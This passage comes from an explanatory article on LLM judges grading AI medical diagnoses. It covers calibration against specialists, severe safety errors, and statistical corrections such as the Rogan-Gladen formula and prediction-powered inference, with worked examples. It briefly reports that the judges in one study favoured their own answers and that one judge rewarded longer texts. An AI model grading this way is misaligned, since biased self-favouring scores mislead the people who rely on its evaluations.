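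The effect is strongest at the ends of the scale, and the dangerous diagnoses are at the low end. Bassett and colleagues counted a diagnosis as a severe safety risk if it scored below 2, or below 2.5 after calibration. This applied to 10% to 18% of each AI model's diagnoses by the original scores, but to 2% at most by the calibrated scores. Yet the specialists gave a safety score of 1 or 2 to about 29% of the diagnoses they scored, according to a calculation from the published error rates. Their sample included older and weaker models, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The calibrated scores are therefore a poor way to count dangerous diagnoses, even though their average is right.

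Calibration also copies the specialists' mistakes. The study's most senior physicians made new diagnoses for 20 cases in which the AI models disagreed most with the specialists. Nine of the ten AI models scored higher against these new diagnoses than the original specialists did. The senior physicians had seen both earlier diagnoses, and the researchers had picked the most disputed cases, so this result doesn't show how often the specialists were wrong overall. But it suggests that a judge could lose points for disagreeing with a mistaken reference.

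### Dangerous diagnoses that raters passed

Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe-risk error when the first specialists scored a diagnosis as dangerous (1 or 2 for safety) and another rater scored it at least three points higher. The judge panel made this error on 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses, and the specialists who re-scored them made it on 16.7%. The researchers estimated a 96.3% probability that the judges' true error rate is lower than the specialists'.

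The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The published numbers correspond to 4 errors in 95 dangerous diagnoses for the judge panel and apparently 2 in 12 for the re-scoring specialists. One fewer error would have halved the specialists' rate to 8.3%. Their true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 48%, and a standard significance test comparing the two groups' error rates gives a p-value of about 0.13.

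The judges' harsh scoring also helped them avoid severe errors, since a rater who scores everything about a point too low will seldom score a dangerous diagnosis three points too high. The 4.2% seems to refer to the scores before calibration, which could bring some of these errors back. If the specialists gave a diagnosis 1 and the judges gave it 3.5, the gap of 2.5 points doesn't count as a severe error, but raising the judges' score by 0.9 would make the gap 3.4, which would count. A hospital that wants judges to flag dangerous diagnoses may therefore do better with the uncalibrated scores.

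Using three judges gave little extra protection against severe errors. At least one judge made a severe error on eight diagnoses, and on five of these at least two of the three judges did. The o3 judge by itself made three severe errors, one fewer than the panel.

Some of the errors had identifiable causes. In one case, the specialists were concerned about how doctors would treat a stroke in a young patient, but the judges didn't have the patient's age. In another, the judges' scores reflected a correct final diagnosis but not the danger of a wrong differential diagnosis on admission. In a third, the specialists mistakenly marked down a diagnosis for omitting tuberculosis, which it had included.

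### Why the judges did not favour their own companies' models

Rouillard and colleagues found no clear favouritism toward models from the judge's own company. They used a regression to estimate how much higher a judge scored answers from its own company's models. The estimates ranged from 0.003 points for the differential diagnosis to 0.041 for the diagnosis, and chance could explain each of them. Even an effect of 0.082 points, the top of the confidence interval for the diagnosis, would shift the panel's average by less than 0.03 points, because each of the three judges comes from a different company.

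By contrast, all eight judges in the study by Ansari and colleagues ranked their own answers higher. The reference answer is a likely reason for the difference, because it can expose a mistake that the judge shares with a related model. Ansari's judges had no expert answer to check against. Both studies hid who wrote each answer, so that cannot explain the difference.

The format may also have limited the judges' favouritism. A diagnosis is short and gives a judge little style to prefer, although the judges also showed little favouritism (0.024 points) on clinical reasoning, which the models wrote in full sentences. The judges also scored one diagnosis at a time, and Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference with this kind of scoring than with pairwise comparison.

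The regression accounts for differences between cases and between judges, but apparently not for the quality of each diagnosing model. If one company's models were better or worse than the rest, that difference could look like a small preference or hide one. The published estimates also combine all three judges, so one judge's favouritism could cancel out another's bias against its own company. The result is good evidence that favouritism was small in this study, but it doesn't show that the same judges would be impartial without a reference answer.

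### Correcting a pass rate

Researchers often need only a system's overall score, such as the share of its answers that are acceptable. They can correct that score without correcting individual grades.

One method uses two properties of the judge. *Sensitivity* is the share of good answers that it passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad answers that it fails. Researchers estimate both from a sample that physicians have also graded. The judge's pass rate is made up of good answers that it rightly passes and bad answers that it wrongly passes:

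observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 - true rate) × (1 - specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)

If a judge passes 80% of a chatbot's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, the true share of good answers is (0.80 + 0.60 - 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 - 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. Out of 1,000 answers, 727 would then be good. The judge would pass 691 of those and 109 of the 273 bad ones, for a total of 800, or 80%.

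This judge also makes systems look more alike. If one system's true rate is 60% and another's is 80%, the judge will pass 73% and 84% of their answers, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 11.

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to model judges and added a confidence interval that reflects the uncertainty in both the judge's pass rate and the physician-graded sample. In one of the paper's examples, where the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, researchers would need about 200 human-graded answers to get an interval less than 10 points wide.

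When the judge is weak, it can be better to average the human grades alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 0.85 on both before the corrected pass rate can be more precise than that average. None of the seven judges they tested on general chatbot comparisons was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier test.

### Prediction-powered inference

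The second method, *prediction-powered inference*, does not require sensitivity or specificity. Researchers measure the judge's average error on the physician-graded sample and use it to correct the judge's average on the whole set:

corrected average = judge's average on all answers + average of (physician's score - judge's score) on the sample

Suppose a judge gives 3,000 diagnoses an average score of 2.9. On a random sample of 300 of them, the physicians' scores average 3.7 and the judge's average 2.8, so the judge scores 0.9 points too low on average. The corrected average is 2.9 + 0.9 = 3.8. The same formula works for pass rates if a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0.

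The correction works even when the judge is badly biased, because the sample shows how large the judge's average error is. How much precision it adds over using the physicians' scores alone depends on how closely the judge's scores follow theirs. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its scores are less informative. *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that PPI++ falls back on the physicians' scores when the judge is useless.

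Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction in large samples. The chatbot with a true rate of 73% shows how much this can matter. The margins below are calculated for 200 randomly chosen answers that physicians have graded and a very large number that only the judge has graded:

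| Method | Expected result | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | Close to 0, but around the wrong value |
| Physicians' 200 grades alone | 73% | ±6.2 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 73% | ±8.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 73% | ±5.2 points |

The judge alone gives the most precise result, but it is the only result that is wrong. The sensitivity and specificity correction is less precise here than the physicians' grades alone, while prediction-powered inference is more precise. Physicians would have to grade about 283 answers to get the same margin as prediction-powered inference without a judge, so a judge of this quality saves about 83 physician grades, and a better one would save more.

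*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search results, where scoring is more complicated because people grade single documents but the score applies to a whole list.

Neither method identifies which answers are bad. A hospital could learn that 27% of a chatbot's answers are unacceptable, but it would still need another way to choose cases for physicians to review.

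### New model versions and new kinds of answers

Both methods assume that the judge makes similar errors on the sample and on the answers being evaluated, but they make this assumption in different ways. Suppose physicians graded a sample of an old chatbot's answers and found half of them good. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, the judge passed 67.5% of them, 17.5 percentage points too many. A new version gives good answers 80% of the time, and the judge passes 84%.

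Prediction-powered inference with the old sample would subtract 17.5 points and give 66.5%, far below the true 80%. The judge's average error shrank because the new chatbot gives fewer bad answers that the judge could wrongly pass. The sensitivity and specificity correction would still give (0.84 + 0.60 - 1) / 0.55 = 80%. Lee and colleagues prefer this correction for that reason, even though it is less precise.

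The correction also fails if the new chatbot's answers are harder to grade. A new version might make subtler mistakes or write in a style the judge scores more highly, and either could change the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this problem with isotonic regression. They calibrated a judge on one system's answers to general questions, using GPT-5's grades as the reference instead of human grades, and applied the curve to four other systems. The calibration worked for three of them, but it overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend grading a small new sample for each system and time period, and either recalibrating or not reporting a score if the average remaining error is clearly not zero.

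In the VALID study, specialists scored diagnoses by 23 AI models, mostly older ones, and the researchers used those scores to fit calibration curves, which they applied to the scores of ten models. Specialists had scored no diagnoses from four of the ten, including GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 ranked first both before and after calibration, so the curves did not create its lead. But its calibrated score of 4.01 depends on the assumption that the judges were as severe with it as with the earlier models.

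Replacing the judge takes less work than replacing the system it grades, because researchers can measure the new judge's errors on answers that physicians have already graded. They do need to know that the judge has changed, which may be difficult if its developer updates it without notice.

### Errors that differ between systems

Comparing two systems is riskier than scoring one, because a small difference in how the judge treats them can outweigh the real difference. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a new version raises a system's true success rate from 63% to 65%. The judge wrongly passes 5% of bad answers from both versions, but it passes 90% of the old version's good answers and only 87% of the new version's. The new version's pass rate is therefore 0.25 points lower, so the improvement looks like a slight decline.

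Such differences occurred in the French medical test described earlier, where Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected acceptable answers from one medical model much more often than from another. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity would give misleading results.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a correction can even make a comparison worse. Two judges graded biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points:

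| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| No correction | -12.7 | -11.5 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, shared by both models | -33.0 | -21.8 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, separate for each model | -0.2 | -6.6 |
| PPI++, separate for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction favored the wrong model with high confidence. This is partly because it divides by sensitivity + specificity - 1, which is 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers at the same rate. For Mistral Large, this divisor was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch between the models. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but with Mistral Large the interval ran from -64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the right winner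 but overstated its lead about threefold.

Fiedler recommends reporting this divisor for each model, together with the difference between models, before anyone relies on a corrected comparison. If the divisor is close to zero, the judge is too poor for any of these corrections to be reliable. A correction can also be wrong when the warning signs look acceptable. This happened on mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied but the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind.

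### How to choose the physician-graded sample

The safest approach is to have physicians grade a random sample from each system. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates this with a made-up example of a student testing a plain-writing feature. The LLM judge gives longer texts higher scores, and the feature makes texts shorter, so the judge's scores show no measurable benefit. The student then grades 15 random texts written with the feature and 15 written without it, without knowing which are which. Prediction-powered inference with these grades shows that the feature helps.

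The sample that physicians grade has to be random. If they grade only the answers on which judges disagree, the judge's error on that sample will probably be larger than on the rest, and the correction will be too large. Song and colleagues also warn against using the same data to train a model and to correct it. A judge fine-tuned on 200 physician-graded answers will probably make fewer errors on those 200 than on new ones, so a correction based on those 200 would be too small.

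Correcting each model with its own sample can require many specialist scores. If VALID had divided its 300 specialist scores of AI diagnoses equally among the ten final models, each would have had 30. If the judges' errors typically vary by about one point from diagnosis to diagnosis, the margin of error for each model's correction would be about ±0.36 points. That would be precise enough to detect that the judges had become a full point more lenient toward a new model, but not to establish which of the top six models was best, because they were within 0.18 points of each other before calibration.
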